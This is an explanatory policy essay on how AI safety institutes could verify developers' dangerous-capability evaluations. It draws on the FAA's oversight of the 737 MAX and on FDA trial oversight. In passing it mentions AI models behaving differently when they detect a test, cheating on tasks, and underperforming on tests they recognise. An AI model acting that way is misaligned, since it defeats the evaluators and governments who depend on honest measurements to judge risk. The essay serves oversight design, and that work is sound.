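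The NSA has a different conflict of interest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises Executive Order 14409 because the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. The NSA also collects foreign intelligence, so it may have its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres, which already do secret technical work for the government, as assessors. They would not depend on developers for money, and the agencies would keep the final decision.

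### What went wrong with the 737 MAX?

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. The manufacturer pays them, but they act for the FAA when they confirm that a design meets the rules. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

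The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from one sensor. MCAS was first designed to move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, but Boeing raised that limit to 2.5 degrees during development. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training didn't know about the increase and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Bad sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

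Delegation wasn't the only cause. The FAA's own staff also missed chances to ask about the software, and the FAA had delegated work for decades while flying became much safer. But delegation made it easy for an important change to go unnoticed, and the people acting for the FAA had reason to keep quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

An AI institute that relied on a developer's evaluation could miss a change in the same way. If the developer tests a model that can only write code, and then gives it the ability to run code before releasing it, the score describes a version that won't be released. The institute needs a requirement that the developer report changes, and a way to detect unreported ones.

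In 2020, Congress tightened the rules by requiring the FAA to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act for it. The FAA also can't delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Similarly, external financial auditors must make the significant judgements themselves.

The FAA also showed how to withdraw reliance and restore it slowly. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it allowed Boeing to issue some of them again. Boeing and the FAA took alternate weeks, which let FAA inspectors compare their findings with Boeing's.

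### Why do drug regulators trust company trials?

Drug companies run and pay for most of the trials used to decide whether their products reach the market. The FDA accepts this evidence because the agency controls much of the process around the trials. A company must submit its trial plan before it gives an experimental drug to patients, and most later trials must appear in a public register. The company then sends the FDA data on individual patients so the agency's statisticians can redo the analysis. Inspectors visit hospitals and compare the submitted data with patients' original records.

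In 2008, Erick Turner and four colleagues showed the value of seeing every result by comparing the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what appeared in medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and researchers published 37 of these. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA had judged only 51% positive.

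An AI institute that sees only a developer's published evaluations is like a doctor who sees only the published trials of an antidepressant. No comparable study exists for AI, so nobody knows whether developers publish their results as selectively as the antidepressant trials were published.

Under a policy in place since 1991, the FDA can also stop reviewing a company's applications if it finds a pattern of untrue statements or similar misconduct that raises significant questions about the data. The company has to investigate, correct the problem and show that its data are reliable before normal review resumes. The FDA applied the policy in 2009 to one of the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy's factories.

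The comparison with AI has limits. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States without the FDA's approval, so it has a strong reason to hand over its data. Drug trials also take years, while an AI developer may release a major model every few months. And an AI model, unlike a drug, may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### A procedure for using developers' tests

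Suppose a developer wants a government institute to use its evaluation of how well a new model can hack. The evaluation has 300 tasks, and the model gets 10 attempts at each, which makes 3,000 runs. The procedure would have five steps.

The developer registers a test plan with the institute before the evaluation begins. The plan identifies the exact version of the model and lists the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts, the scoring rules and the score that would trigger stronger safeguards. The developer can change the plan later but has to record the change and the reason. It must also report every run, including any it stopped because a server crashed, so that the institute can see whether crashes happened mostly when the model was doing well.

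Next, the institute gets access to the raw logs, preferably in a store that the developer's evaluation team can't edit. Staff read a random sample of runs and every run that software flags as odd. They look for refusals, broken tools, cheating and signs that the model recognised the test. They can also compare the number of runs with the computing bills. If the developer paid for 9,000 runs and reported 3,000, it should account for the other 6,000.

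The institute then reruns a random sample. It should choose the tasks only after the developer has submitted its results, so that the developer can't take extra care with the right ones. Suppose the model succeeded in 30% of its attempts, and the institute repeats 60 of the 300 tasks with 10 attempts each. If the attempts are independent, chance alone would keep the two scores for those 60 tasks within about five percentage points of each other 95% of the time:

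1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 600) ≈ 0.052

A larger gap needs an explanation. As with the biology evaluation, a smaller gap doesn't show that the method was good. The institute should therefore also have an expert spend a few days trying to beat the developer's score with better prompts and tools. If the expert raises the score from 30% to 45%, for example, the institute should use 45%.

In the fourth step, the institute writes 100 secret tasks and first checks their difficulty on an older model. Suppose the older model scores 20% on both the secret tasks and the developer's. If the new model scores 45% on the developer's tasks and only 30% on the secret ones, the gap is 15 points, while chance would usually produce a gap of at most about 11. The new model may have seen the developer's tasks in training, or found a way to cheat on them. If the new model instead does much better on the secret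 tasks, it may be underperforming on tests it recognises, or the developer may have tested it badly.

Keeping the tasks secret is hard because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can read whatever the institute sends. The institute could require servers that keep no records, or use each task only once. NIST, the American standards institute, seems to be trying something similar on a larger scale. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST announced a platform that will use "exclusive data" to grade models in selected areas.

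Finally, the institute and the developer agree in advance when the institute will stop relying on the developer's tests:

| What the institute finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| A scoring mistake that the developer explains and corrects | Keeps using the evaluation, but reruns more tasks next time |
| Unreported runs or changes to the plan, apparently by accident | Rejects this evaluation and runs its own |
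| A released model that differs materially from the tested one | Treats the results as out of date and asks for new tests |
| Deleted logs or deliberately false results | Stops using all of the developer's evaluations and tells other governments |

In the last case, the institute could start relying on the developer again the way the FAA did. It would let the developer run some evaluations, have government staff run others, and compare the results.

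The AI Office could use its existing powers to require most of this evidence, at least for models covered by the AI Act, but AISI and CAISI would have to negotiate for it. If a developer refused to show its logs, either institute could still describe the developer's results to ministers, but as unchecked claims by the company. The institute would also have to judge whether the risk was acceptable, even if it confirmed every test result.

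### The case for separate government tests

The best argument for relying on developers' tests is that governments don't have enough testers. Suppose an institute has 20 testers who each work 220 days a year, for a total of 4,400 days. If four developers each release three major models a year, and the institute tests each model for five risks, it has 60 evaluations to do. If each evaluation takes 100 days of work from scratch, the institute would need 6,000 days, so it would have to skip some models or do shallow work on all of them.

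Developers also know their own models best. They can often draw out more of a model's capabilities than an outsider who received it two weeks ago, and they can test unfinished versions months before a government has access to any version. The procedure uses this knowledge while making it harder to hide bad results.

A developer that wants to release its model has a reason to stop testing once the results are good enough. Government testers may use different methods and so make different mistakes. They may also know things that developers don't, such as classified details of how foreign hackers work or which steps in building a weapon are hardest. A government would be unwise to give a company those details so that it could write a better test. And people may not accept that a model is safe if the only tests came from the company selling it, even if a government checked the company's documentation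 carefully.

Governments can't fully separate their testing from developers, because even a government's own tests use a model that the developer supplies, often on the developer's servers. The voluntary American framework also depends on developers' cooperation. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the framework could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. A government that wants to do all its own testing therefore needs a law guaranteeing access to models more than it needs a rule against reading developers' results.

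With that access, the sensible compromise is for the institute to test the two worst risks from scratch, perhaps biological weapons and hacking, and use the procedure for the other three. The 24 full evaluations would take 100 days each and the 36 checked ones 40 days each, for a total of 3,840 days, which the institute's 20 testers could manage.

They could spend some of the remaining 560 days running full evaluations of the other three risks on a few randomly chosen models. Developers wouldn't know in advance which of their tests the government would repeat. The testers would also stay in practice, because people who only read other people's logs probably get worse at noticing what is missing from them.
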